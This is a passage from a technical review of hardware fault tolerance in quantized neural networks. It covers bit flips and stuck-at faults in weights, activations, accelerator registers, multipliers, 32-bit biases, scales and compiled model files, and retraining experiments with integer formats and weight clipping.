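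Input pixels are fragile even though they receive very few flips. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, or 24,576 bits, so a bit error rate of 0.1% flips about 25 bits per image. About three of these are most significant bits, and each changes a colour value by half the brightness range. These 25 flips raised the error by 5.8 percentage points, while about 44,000 flips in the network's 5.5 million weights raised it by 0.4 points.

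Activations are also vulnerable in networks with 1-bit and 2-bit numbers, according to *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference*. In the 1-bit network, 100 simulated events that each flipped several bits reduced accuracy by 19.25% in the worst case, but the average loss was negligible.

Activations probably also lose their advantage over weights in late layers, because a wrong activation there reaches more outputs than a wrong weight does, and in a fully connected layer it reaches all of them. These experiments did not compare activations and weights layer by layer, but faults in arithmetic circuits provide indirect evidence. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, found that such faults changed the predicted class more often in fully connected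 layers than in convolutional layers. They explain that a fault in a fully connected layer spreads to all the activations at once and can directly change the ranking of the classes.

A single wrong activation rarely changes a network's output. In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues list results from a later study of INT8 networks on ImageNet. One transient error in an activation changed the output in 0.15% of cases for VGG19, 0.25% for ResNet50 and 0.8% for AlexNet.

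### From one faulty register to many wrong outputs

A number passes through several registers in a chip on its way to the output, and the damage from a bit flip depends on which register contains it. The table shows how far one flip spreads in a systolic array with eight columns and how much it can change a sum, in accumulator steps. Activations move through this array from left to right, and each column computes one output channel.

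| Register with the flip | Wrong outputs | Largest change to a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, entering at the left edge | Up to 8, at one position in 8 channels | 16,256 |
| Weight, used 100 more times before replacement | Up to 100, all in one channel | 32,640 |
| Multiplier output, 16 bits | 1 | 32,768 |
| Partial sum or accumulator, 32 bits | 1 | 2.1 billion |

A flip in an activation halfway across the array reaches only the four columns to its right.

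A flip in the accumulator affects only one output, but it can change that output far more than a flip elsewhere can. Suppose the chip multiplies the final sum by 0.004 to convert it to 8 bits, as in the earlier example. A flip in one of the lowest seven bits then changes the output by about a quarter of a step or less, and rounding usually removes the change. A flip in any of the top 16 bits changes the output by at least 262 steps, which is more than the whole 8-bit range, so the output becomes its maximum or minimum value. If the flip lowers the sum, ReLU may mask the error.

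This agrees with the circuit simulations by Jonckers and colleagues, in which the 32-bit registers inside the array and the 32-bit accumulators were the most vulnerable. They attribute this to the range of values a register holds and how long its contents remain in use.

The effect of a flip also depends on the network and its training data. In the same simulations, a flip was ten times less likely to change the class in LeNet than in a network of three fully connected layers trained on the same handwritten digits. In a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, a flip was more than ten times more likely to change the class than in the LeNet trained on digits. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the increase to lower accuracy (70.8%, compared with 98.6% on digits), which fits the earlier evidence that networks with spare accuracy tolerate faults better.

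A bit flip late in the circuit passes through fewer operations that could mask it. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) divides the pipeline's registers into eight groups and estimates how often a fault in each group reaches the pipeline's output. Faults were especially likely to reach the output from the registers used to round the finished sum and apply the activation function. This measure counts any wrong output value, whether or not the predicted class changes.

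A single flipped register bit can change several bits of the result. If the lowest bit of a weight of 5 flips, the weight becomes 4, and its product with an activation of 100 changes from 500 to 400, which differs from 500 in three binary digits. The array may then repeat the error in several outputs. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENFOR-SA* that software tools miss this effect when they flip bits directly in a layer's weights or outputs.

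Tonetto and colleagues' tool runs an INT8 network in ordinary software and simulates the circuit only for the small block of the matrix multiplication that contains the fault. It can also inject faults into the control signals that pass between the circuit's processing elements. These signals don't correspond to any of the network's stored numbers. The researchers tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on a simulated 8 × 8 array of processing elements. Injecting faults with the tool took on average only 6% longer than in software alone. They injected nearly 42 million faults across their experiments, including the software-only runs.

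### Faults in buffers and faults in latches

Li and colleagues separate faults in latches, the small storage elements between arithmetic steps, from faults in buffers. The circuit reads a value in a latch once but may read a value in a buffer many times. They simulated 3,000 random flips in each of the several kinds of buffer in the Eyeriss accelerator, using 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The table gives the share of flips that changed the top class.

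| Network | Global buffer (activations for the next layer) | Weight buffer | Input register | Partial-sum register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |

In the three ImageNet networks, flips in the weight buffer changed the predicted class 20 to 140 times as often as flips in the global buffer. This resembles the result in Ares. The number format again favours activations because it covers about ±32, far more than weights usually need, while activations in AlexNet's first layer range from about −690 to 660 and reach its limits. An INT8 format with a range fitted to each layer's weights should reduce the gap.

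Flips in the input and partial-sum registers did little harm in these three networks because the circuit soon overwrites those registers. A wrong value in the input register affects one row of a feature map, and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition.

ConvNet's results are hard to explain. Li and colleagues attribute them to its few layers and lack of normalization, but the INT8 LeNet is also shallow, and only 0.15% of flips in it changed whether an answer was right. If two-thirds of all weight flips change ConvNet's answer, even flips that change one weight by about 0.03 must often do so.

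Buffers also contain far more bits than latches. For NiN, Li and colleagues estimate 3.9 failures per billion hours from the weight buffers and 0.004 from the latches in the arithmetic circuits. Most wrong answers caused by particle strikes would therefore come from bit flips in the buffers, unless error-correcting code (ECC) protects them.

### Stuck bits and the number of cycles

Unlike a transient flip, a stuck-at fault in an arithmetic circuit is present in every calculation that uses the circuit. The harm it does depends on what share of the network's calculations that circuit performs.

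Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018), in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, simulated faults in a fully connected network that recognizes handwritten digits, using about 1.5 million weights and 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They injected the faults into the registers for inputs, weights and intermediate results, and took the median of 1,000 trials.

Faults in the intermediate registers did the most harm. These registers have the widest range, and their errors go directly into the sum. Most weight errors shrink before they reach the sum, because the circuit multiplies each weight by an input and 84.5% of the inputs are between 0 and 0.1. Bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0, because the data contain on average 6.5 times as many zeros as ones, so a stuck 1 is wrong more often.

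Transient faults did more harm in layers near the output, where fewer activation functions remain to mask them, but persistent faults did less harm there. Salami and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of persistent faults to the number of clock cycles each layer needs. With 64 processing elements working in parallel, the first layer's 802,816 multiplications take 12,544 cycles, while the last layer's 1,280 take 20. A stuck register in one element can therefore corrupt 12,544 products in the first layer but only 20 in the last. Another possible reason is that a stuck bit in the last layer affects all ten class scores, and an error that shifts them all equally does not change which is highest.

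The same reasoning predicts that a fault does less harm when more circuits share the work. Salami and colleagues confirmed this for persistent faults, which caused fewer wrong answers each time the number of processing elements increased, from 64 to 256 and then to 1,024. Transient faults did about the same harm at all three sizes. These results are medians, so they do not show rare, severe failures.

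However, a few permanent faults can lower accuracy even in a large array. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated an array like the one in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Accuracy dropped sharply when as few as 0.006% of the processing elements were faulty, which is about four elements in a 256 × 256 array, the size used in Google's first TPU.

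### One stuck wire in a shared multiplier

The most severe case is a processor with a single multiplier. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, ran a gate-level simulation of the 32-bit integer multiplier in a small processor core. The circuit has 1,608 places where a wire can be stuck at 0 or 1, which gives 3,216 possible faults. They tested 1,174 randomly chosen faults one at a time, on 2,000 images per dataset.

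A pair of 8-bit integers has only 65,536 possible combinations of values, so the researchers calculated all the faulty products in advance and stored them in a table. For each multiplication in its convolutional layers, the network then looked up the product in the table instead of simulating the circuit again.

| INT8 network | CIFAR-10, no fault | CIFAR-10, average with one fault | Traffic signs, no fault | Traffic signs, average with one fault |
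|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 91.6% | 17.9% | 88.3% | 24.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.6% | 16.9% | 89.2% | 24.4% |
| ResNet18 | 92.8% | 20.8% | 93.1% | 26.3% |
| ResNet34 | 92.1% | 20.5% | 94.4% | 26.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by an average of 72.7 percentage points across these networks and versions with unsigned 8-bit integers. Most individual faults either reduced accuracy slightly or left the network guessing, and almost none had an effect in between. If harmless faults leave CIFAR-10 accuracy unchanged and ruinous ones reduce it to 10%, the averages imply that only about 9% to 13% of the faults were harmless. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that 99% of single bit flips in stored weights caused no observable loss of accuracy.

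The difference arises because a circuit fault can repeat the same error across many products. Suppose a filter adds 576 products, and a fault makes the product bit with place value 1,024 always read 1. If half the products should have a 0 there, the fault adds 1,024 to each of those 288 products, or 294,912 in total. With the same conversion factor of 0.004, the output should rise by about 1,180 steps, although an 8-bit output has only 256 possible values. An MSB flip in one weight, multiplied by an activation of 100, would change the same output by about 51 steps.

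The errors from this stuck bit also all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling, and they occur in every channel of every convolution. Zero activations do not prevent the errors, because the faulty multiplier returns 1,024 even when the correct product is zero.

The multiplier's width probably makes its faults more harmful. The product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits, so the top 16 bits of a 32-bit result should only repeat the sign. If one of these upper bits is stuck at 1, every positive product changes by at least 65,536.

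Porsia and colleagues conclude that quantized networks may be less robust than earlier studies suggested. Their results show that an INT8 network cannot tolerate most stuck-at faults in a multiplier that it uses for every convolution. The experiment did not include floating-point networks running on a faulty floating-point multiplier, so it does not show that quantization made the network more fragile.

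The results do not apply directly to accelerators with many multipliers either. Porsia and colleagues cite an earlier study of stuck bits in an accelerator's registers, in which 8-bit ResNet18 and VGG16 networks lost a median of 10% of their accuracy at an error rate of 2.1% and failed completely at 5.5%.

### Error patterns from gate-level faults in a GPU

Software experiments often assume that a hardware fault flips one bit in one value. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, using a gate-level model of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They injected stuck-at faults while the model ran 63 small programs that add and multiply numbers or matrices, then compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The experiments took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of silent data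 corruption.

These cases contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case. In 50.7% of the wrong values, every bit was zero. Another 48.3% were ordinary numbers with one or more flipped bits, and 1.0% were infinite or invalid. Among the ordinary numbers, single-bit flips made up at most 40% for each hardware unit, and low bits flipped more often than high ones.

The type of error depended on which unit was faulty. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, mostly by leaving zeros, while faults in arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because a GPU runs the same operation on many numbers in parallel on shared circuits.

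The percentages count wrong values, not faults, so a few control faults that corrupt large areas of memory can dominate them. The many zeros are also partly due to the experiment's design, because the output memory initially held zeros and a fault that prevents a calculation leaves them in place. In a running classifier, the same memory might still hold activations from an earlier layer.

Single-flip simulations are a reasonable model for isolated errors in stored weights or activations, but a poor one for permanent faults in a GPU's logic. Flipping one activation greatly understates how many values such a fault corrupts. But choosing the bit at random exaggerates the typical size of each error, because actual faults flip high bits less often, and replacing a value with a real zero changes it by no more than its own magnitude. That limit may not hold in INT8, where a stored 0 is 128 steps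 above a real value of zero if the zero point is −128.

*EDEN* (2019) studied networks that run with unreliable main memory, injecting errors into both weights and activations. Here too, aligned errors did more harm than scattered ones. ResNet101 lost accuracy earliest when errors lined up along the memory's columns and hit the most significant bits of many values. When errors clustered along rows, the 4-bit version was the least tolerant, since one weak row corrupted many neighbouring values.

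Tung and colleagues recommend that software simulators use separate error patterns for each hardware unit, including zeroed values, multi-bit flips and regularly spaced errors. Their test programs did not include image classifiers, so the effect of these patterns on accuracy remains unmeasured. Single activation errors change an INT8 network's output 0.15% to 0.8% of the time, but without that measurement, this range cannot be used to estimate how often a permanent logic fault does.

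## Flipping biases, scales and program code in deployed models

Most of the simulations so far flipped bits only in weights, activations or arithmetic circuits. A deployed model also stores biases, scales, zero points and the instructions that specify which operations the chip runs. Most of these take up little space in a large network, but one flip in the wrong place can ruin the accuracy of a network that tolerates hundreds of flipped weight bits.

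### Biases compared with weights

Abumandour and colleagues compared the effects of single random bit flips in the biases and weights of six INT8 networks that store their biases as 32-bit integers. Four classify CIFAR-10 images (ResNet8, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), MobileNetV1 detects whether a photograph contains a person, and DS-CNN recognizes spoken commands. For each array of weights or biases, they flipped one random bit, measured the squared change in the class scores, and averaged this over 200 trials.

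A flip in the median bias array moved the scores roughly 8 to 110 times as far as a flip in the median weight array (65 to 12,000 times in squared change). In ResNet18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for a bias flip and zero for a weight flip. The median bias flip also changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for the median weight flip.

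An earlier exhaustive test found the same pattern. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) used TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) to flip each parameter bit of three small networks in turn. Nearly all flips had little effect, but a single flip could push accuracy below chance if it fell in one of the few short stretches of data that contained the 32-bit values.

Biases are fragile because they have many more bits than their usual values need. In the worked example from the start, the chip stores a bias of 0.3 as the integer 1,500, which fits in 11 of the 32 bits. Flipping the bit with place value 2²⁰ raises the bias from 0.3 to about 210. After conversion to 8 bits, the output should rise by about 4,200 steps, far beyond its range. As in an accumulator, a flip in any of the top 16 bits shifts the output by more than its full range, so half of all random flips in this bias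 do so. The MSB flip in a weight shifted the output by only about 51 steps.

A bit flip in a bias, unlike one in an accumulator, shifts the whole channel at every position and for every image until the device reloads the model. Clipping does not correct this shift. Abumandour and colleagues point out that a flip in a high bit drives the channel to one end of its 8-bit range on every input, and clipping then keeps it there. Later layers receive a constant instead of a feature map.

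### How often a random flip hits a bias

Experiments that spread flips evenly over a network seldom reveal the problem because biases are rare. In the six networks, 8-bit values make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits. If the other 0.2% are 32-bit biases, as in ResNet18, one random flip in 500 hits a bias. An experiment with 32 random flips per trial would then damage a bias in only about 6% of trials, too few to affect the median.

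Abumandour and colleagues also ran this experiment, with up to 32 flips per image or speech network, and median accuracy hardly changed in most of the networks. The exception was DS-CNN, where biases hold 9.7% of the parameter bits. On average, about three of 32 flips hit its biases, and 33.4% of the trials ended at or below chance accuracy.

Biases make up only 0.2% of ResNet18's parameter bits, but they could cause most of the average accuracy loss. The network has about 90 million parameter bits, so at a bit error rate (BER) of one in a million, about 90 bits are wrong and one device in six has at least one flipped bias bit. If half of those devices lose 75 points or more, average accuracy falls by at least 6 points. For comparison, 100 random weight flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet by about 0.6%. This 6-point estimate may be too high, because more than half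 of ResNet18's biases are in its last group of layers, where a flip may do less harm than in the median trial.

Two common ways of shrinking a network increase the proportion of bias bits. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the weight bits but leaves the biases at 32 bits, so their share nearly doubles. Removing half of the channels in every layer leaves half of the biases but only about a quarter of the weights, because each filter also has fewer inputs, so the biases' share again roughly doubles. Either way, the smaller network receives fewer flips at equal BER, but each flip is more likely to hit a bias.

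### Which biases and which bits matter

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) shows in more detail which bias flips do harm. The researchers flipped bits in a U-Net, a segmentation network that labels each pixel, and counted the pixels in driving scenes whose label changed. The network has 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. A U-Net shrinks the image through a series of layers, called the encoder, and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry the outputs of early layers directly to late ones.

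Weight flips had a visible effect only in the first layer. In the biases, flips below bit 9 (counting the lowest bit as 0) changed nothing, flips in bits 9 to 12 changed very little, and flips in bits 17 to 30 did serious damage. The largest biases in the layers that matter most are around 2¹⁷, so the harmful bits are above the normal range. Beyond that range, flipping a higher bit did no more harm because the output had already reached its limit.

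The sign of the bias also mattered. In two's complement, the unused upper bits of a positive number are zeros, so flipping one makes the number much larger. In a negative number those bits are ones, so flipping one makes the number much more negative, and ReLU then sets the channel to zero. This does little harm if the channel was already mostly inactive. In several encoder layers, the error rate closely followed the share of positive biases.

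In the INT8 LeNet, by contrast, the directions of the critical bias flips imply that most made a negative bias more negative. LeNet's first layer has only a few channels, so silencing one probably removes information that the others cannot replace.

In the output layer, the damage from a flip that greatly increases a bias's magnitude depends on the bias's sign. The U-Net has six output biases, one for each class, and three are positive and three negative. If the bias is positive, the network assigns every pixel to that bias's class and mislabels all pixels from the other classes. If it is negative, the network never chooses that class and mislabels only the pixels that belong to it.

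| Output bias | Share of pixels in that class | Labels changed by a flip in bits 17–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,355 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| 300 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 923 | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| −1,494 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| −187 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| −25,983 | 0% | 0% |

The average is 37.1%, and the injected flips changed 37.6% of the labels. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier with ten equally common classes. A very large positive bias on one output reduces accuracy to 10%, while a very large negative one causes new errors only on images of that output's class.

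Early layers were again the most sensitive. In the deepest part of the U-Net, flipping even the highest bit of a bias changed nothing. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute this to the very small weights there. Small weights also mean a small scale, which the bias shares, so each integer step of the bias represents a smaller real value. The skip connections also let information bypass this part, so the result may not apply to the deep layers of an ordinary classifier.

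With the same number of random bit flips, a pruned U-Net made far more errors than the full network, which has about 100 times as many parameters. The tests injected between 1 and 2,000 flips into each network, and every test was repeated 150 times. At the same bit error rate, however, the pruned network would receive only about a hundredth as many flips as the full one.

### Flipping every bit of a compiled model

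Before an accelerator can run a network, a compiler turns it into a file of instructions and data. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) flipped every bit of such a file, one at a time. Their network recognizes handwritten digits with 93.12% accuracy and runs on AMD-Xilinx's DPU, an accelerator built from reconfigurable logic. The compiled file is 5.8 kilobytes, or about 47,000 bits. After each flip, they loaded the file on the actual device and ran the 10,000 test images. The device froze so often that a second computer had to monitor and reset it automatically.

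They then repeated the experiment with the same network in TorchScript, a file format for running PyTorch models on ordinary processors.

| Outcome of one flipped bit | DPU file | TorchScript file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaffected | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy falls by less than a fifth | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy falls by a fifth or more | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Program fails | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| System locks up | 8.1% | 0.3% |

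In the DPU file, 21% of the bits caused a severe failure when flipped, meaning a crash, a lock-up or a loss of at least a fifth of the original accuracy. These bits were spread very unevenly over the file.

| Part of the DPU file | Size in bytes | Bits that cause a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.3% |
| Program code for the three layers | 1,672 | 28% |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
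| First table of names | 544 | 8% |
| Second table of names | 800 | 26% |
| Symbol table | 432 | 16% |
| File footer | 764 | 39% |

Only about 15 of the 4,544 weight and bias bits caused a severe failure, which agrees with the weight-only experiments. The damaging flips in this region were in the top two bits of the ten output biases, and the worst reduced accuracy to 46.28%. No flip in the region crashed the program or froze the device.

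Flips elsewhere caused failures that a simulation of the network's arithmetic cannot reproduce. The program searches for the input and output layers by name, so it stopped when a flip changed a letter in either name. Damage to the names of certain file regions froze the device, because its driver requires those exact names. In the program code, flips in some instructions mostly caused lock-ups, while flips in others only lowered accuracy. Gongye and Fei suspect that the instructions that caused lock-ups load and save data, but they could not confirm this because AMD does not publish the instruction set.

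The 21% applies to a tiny network, in which weights and biases make up a tenth of the file. Gongye and Fei found a similar share in a 10.1-kilobyte model, which is still thousands of times smaller than ResNet-50. They observed that only the code and the weights grow with the network, so the names and other tables would be a negligible part of a large file. Suppose a network has 25 megabytes of weights and 1 megabyte of code, and flipping any of 28% of the code bits causes a severe failure. About 1% of random flips would then hit one of those bits, which is still five times the share that hits a bias in ResNet18.

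Another limitation is that the flips were already in the file when the program loaded it, so the results apply more directly to corrupted storage than to flips during operation. For example, a flip in a layer's name may have no effect once the program has used that name to find the layer. Flips in code, weights or scales still matter if the accelerator keeps reading them from memory.

### Scales and zero points

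Gongye and Fei looked for instructions in which a bit flip lowered accuracy without causing a crash. They trained several networks with the same structure, compiled them and compared the files in four-byte blocks. The code differed when the networks' scales differed and was otherwise identical. The compiler had therefore written the scales directly into the instructions, and these were among the positions where one flip could reduce accuracy to chance.

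Flipping one bit of a layer's scale can corrupt most of the layer's outputs. After a layer adds up its products, this hardware divides the total by the scale to bring it back to 8 bits. In one paper's example, the scale is 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping its highest bit leaves 00000110, which is 6, so every output becomes about 22 times (134/6) its correct value. An output that should be 10 becomes 223, which the chip clips to 127. Only outputs from −5 to 5 are small enough to avoid clipping, so most values end up at either end of the range.

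Gongye and Fei measured the loss of information with entropy, the average number of bits of information per value. Entropy fell from 4.9 bits to 2.0, and the network did no better than guessing. A flip from 6 to 134 would also destroy information, because it would squeeze all the outputs into a few integers around zero.

They then tested two 8-bit ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit scales, flipping the highest bit of the scale in one layer at a time. In ResNet-18, which starts at 72.2% accuracy, more than half of these flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In ResNet-50, which starts at 77.3%, 35% of them did.

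Layers near the input were the most sensitive. Gongye and Fei use information theory to explain that later layers cannot recover information that an early layer has destroyed. In ResNet-18, every second layer had a residual connection around it, and these layers held up better, though they still lost accuracy. This is better evidence that residual connections protect a layer than the comparison between ResNet-18's first convolution and its later blocks, because the pattern alternates from layer to layer within one network.

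Random flips seldom hit the highest bit of these scales. ResNet-18 has 17 such scales, so their highest bits make up about one in 5.5 million parameter bits. In this format, random flips are far more likely to hit biases. If each output channel has its own 32-bit scale, however, scales take up as many bits as 32-bit biases, though each flip in a scale then damages only one channel.

Bacellar and colleagues give a formula for the share of a layer's bits that belong to its scale and zero point. If a layer has n weights of B bits each, and the scale and zero point have Bₛ and B_z bits, the share is

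(Bₛ + B_z) / (nB + Bₛ + B_z)

In a layer with 36,864 INT8 weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, the scale and zero point take up 40 of the 294,952 bits, so about one in 7,400 uniformly random flips hits them.

A wrong scale multiplies every weight in the layer by the same factor, while a wrong zero point shifts every weight by the same amount. The shift is dangerous because its effects add up across a neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron has 576 inputs, all equal to 1. Changing one weight by 128 steps changes the sum by 128, but changing the zero point by 128 steps changes it by 73,728. In Bacellar and colleagues' variance formula, the contribution from independent weight errors is proportional to Σxᵢ², and that from a zero-point error is proportional to (Σxᵢ)². With these inputs, the zero point adds 576 times as much expected squared error as all 576 weights together, even after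 allowing for how rarely it flips.

Google's scheme avoids this fault in the weights, whose zero point is always 0, but not in the activations. In the TorchScript file, flips in the input layer's scale or zero point often crashed the program or severely reduced accuracy. TorchScript stores scales as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and flips in their exponents were also harmful in the other layers.

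### How the file format and compiler change the result

The claim that quantized networks are robust to bit flips is based mainly on experiments with weights. It holds for random flips in 8-bit weights, but a deployed model can fail in other ways, and how often it does depends on the software that produced the model file.

Bias width is one such choice. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) notes that TensorFlow Lite stores biases in 32 bits, while Vitis AI, the software that compiles networks for the DPU, stores them in 8. In a pruned U-Net with 32-bit biases, only the biases were sensitive to flips. An 8-bit bias lacks the unused upper bits where flips cause most of the damage, which may be one reason why so few flips in the DPU's weight and bias region were severe. The narrower format barely affected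 this network's accuracy, with a standard measure of overlap between predicted and correct regions differing by less than 0.08 points between the two versions, but other networks may lose more.

The format also affects whether a fault stops the program or silently changes its output. In TorchScript, 40% of flips caused an execution failure and only 1.6% lowered accuracy without one. In the DPU file, 19.4% lowered accuracy without stopping the program. TorchScript code is high-level text that an interpreter must read, and nearly 90% of flips in the file's header made the program fail. The DPU's compact binary code more often keeps running after a flip, but with a wrong number in it. A crash is easier to detect and repair than a wrong label, so TorchScript is not necessarily the more dangerous format, even though it fails more often.

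TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers runs neural networks on the small processors in sensors and appliances. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021) describes how it stores a network's structure as a kind of code that the device interprets while it runs. This code can take up a lot of space in a small model. The DS-CNN file in Abumandour's thesis is 56 kilobytes, but the figures from the 2026 study imply that its weights and biases occupy only about 24 kilobytes. More than half of the file would then be something other than parameters, and neither the thesis nor the 2026 study flipped those bits.

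The different denominators also explain why the two studies report different shares for biases. The 32-bit values make up 4.1% of the DS-CNN file in the thesis and 9.7% of the parameter bits in the later study. The first figure applies when any bit in the file can flip, and the second when only parameter bits can.

Some devices keep biases, scales or code in a separate memory from the weights, which may have a different error rate. A BER threshold measured by flipping only weights still applies if that separate memory is reliable, but it is too high if everything shares one unreliable memory. For ResNet18 with 32-bit biases, a BER of 10⁻⁷ would flip only about nine weight bits per device, but one device in 60 would already have a flipped bias bit.

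## Retraining experiments: how quantization and training change fault tolerance

When studies compare different networks, the networks usually vary in size, task and number format at once, so the comparison rarely isolates the cause of a difference in fault tolerance. Retraining experiments come closer because researchers change one choice, such as the integer format or the training method, then retrain the network and repeat the bit flips.

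### Five integer formats for one network

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, trained a small image classifier with several ways of converting its weights to integers. The same team's longer follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, gives the fullest results. The classifier, SimpleNet, has 5.5 million weights and classifies CIFAR-10 images. The researchers trained it with quantized weights, so it could adapt to each format. They also quantized its biases and normalization parameters to 8 bits, so the tests don't cover the fragile 32-bit biases of many deployed models.

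The table gives test error in percent, averaged over 50 random patterns of flips at each bit error rate (BER). Guessing would give 90%.

| 8-bit format | No flips | BER 0.01% | BER 0.1% | BER 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range for all layers | 4.6 | 10.7 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| Symmetric range for each layer | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Asymmetric range for each layer | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 40.8 |
| Asymmetric range, unsigned integers | 4.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
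| Asymmetric range, unsigned integers, rounding | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 11.3 |

Without flips, all five versions are about equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

The largest improvement comes from giving each layer its own range, so that the largest weight in the network no longer sets the range for layers with small weights.

The next step, switching to an asymmetric range, raised the error from 24.8% to 40.8% at a BER of 0.5%. An asymmetric range runs from a layer's smallest weight to its largest, instead of extending equally far on both sides of zero. The error rose even though this range is narrower, which should reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this to the top bit of a signed integer no longer matching the sign of the weight.

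The theorem for a single neuron suggests a more specific cause. On average, flips change a stored integer q by −p(1 + 2q), which moves it towards the middle of the range. In a symmetric range the middle is zero, so the average shifts in positive and negative weights largely cancel. In a range from −0.6 to 1.0, the middle is 0.2 and a weight of zero is stored as −32, so flips move all the small weights upwards on average. At a BER of 0.5%, a neuron with 4,608 zero weights and inputs of 1 would shift by about 1,450 steps on average, twice the typical random error of about 710.

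Switching from signed integers (−128 to 127) to unsigned integers (0 to 255) cut the error at a BER of 0.5% from 40.8% to 17.0%. The researchers consider unsigned integers more meaningful for a range that is not centred on zero, but the arithmetic does little to explain such a large gain. Adding 128 to a two's-complement integer only inverts its top bit, so flipping any given bit changes the weight by the same amount in either format. The researchers add 127 rather than 128, which makes almost no difference. The gain may instead come from how the software handles fractions in each format, or from chance differences between training runs.

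Software often converts a number to an integer by dropping its fraction, so 5.9 becomes 5. A network can learn to compensate for the resulting rounding errors during training, but the researchers argue that bit flips then magnify them. Rounding to the nearest integer instead lowered the network's error from 17.0% to 11.3% at a BER of 0.5%.

Rounding had a far larger effect with 4-bit weights. Without it, the error was 5.8% with no flips but about 90% at every BER from 0.01% to 1.5%. Since the error did not grow with the number of flips, it probably had another cause. The published training procedure converts the weights back to real numbers before returning them, so the software must convert them to integers again before flipping bits. Dropping fractions a second time could move many weights by another whole step, which in a 4-bit format is about a fifteenth of the range. Part of the benefit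 of rounding may therefore have little to do with bit flips.

With rounding, the 4-bit network had an error of 7.7% at a BER of 0.5%, compared with 11.3% for the best 8-bit format. However, the researchers also kept the 4-bit network's weights between −0.1 and 0.1. An 8-bit network with the same limit had an error of 7.0%, so these results don't show that using fewer bits helps.

### Why limiting the weights helps

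Weight clipping limits the size of every weight during training. After each update, the software moves any weight beyond the limit back to it. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* compares several limits, using the best of the five formats.

| Limit on 8-bit weights | Error without flips | Error at a BER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| ±0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| ±0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
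| ±0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| ±0.15, with label smoothing | 4.7% | 29.4% |
| Separate limits for each layer, at most ±0.2 | 4.7% | 6.5% |

The researchers attribute the improvement to training, which rewards confident predictions. A confident prediction requires the correct class to score much higher than the others. When no weight can be large, the network can produce that gap only by using more of its weights, so each one matters less. Smaller weights alone do not explain the improvement, because the errors from bit flips shrink in proportion to the weights.

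They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network toward 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. With the limit still in place, label smoothing raised the error at a BER of 1% from 13.1% to 29.4%, almost as high as with no limit. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from the limit itself.

Using more weights also narrows the range relative to a typical weight, which should help according to the theory. At a BER of 1%, a limit of ±0.1 raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the weights from −0.7 to 2.3 decibels. This halved the squared error relative to the weights, as halving the BER would. The network without a limit had an error of 11.3% at a BER of 0.5%, and the one with a limit had 8.9% at 1%. The narrower relative range can therefore account for most of the fall from 32.1% to 8.9%.

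Separate limits work better because a single limit may restrict only a few layers, since the first convolution and the final layer usually have much larger weights than the rest.

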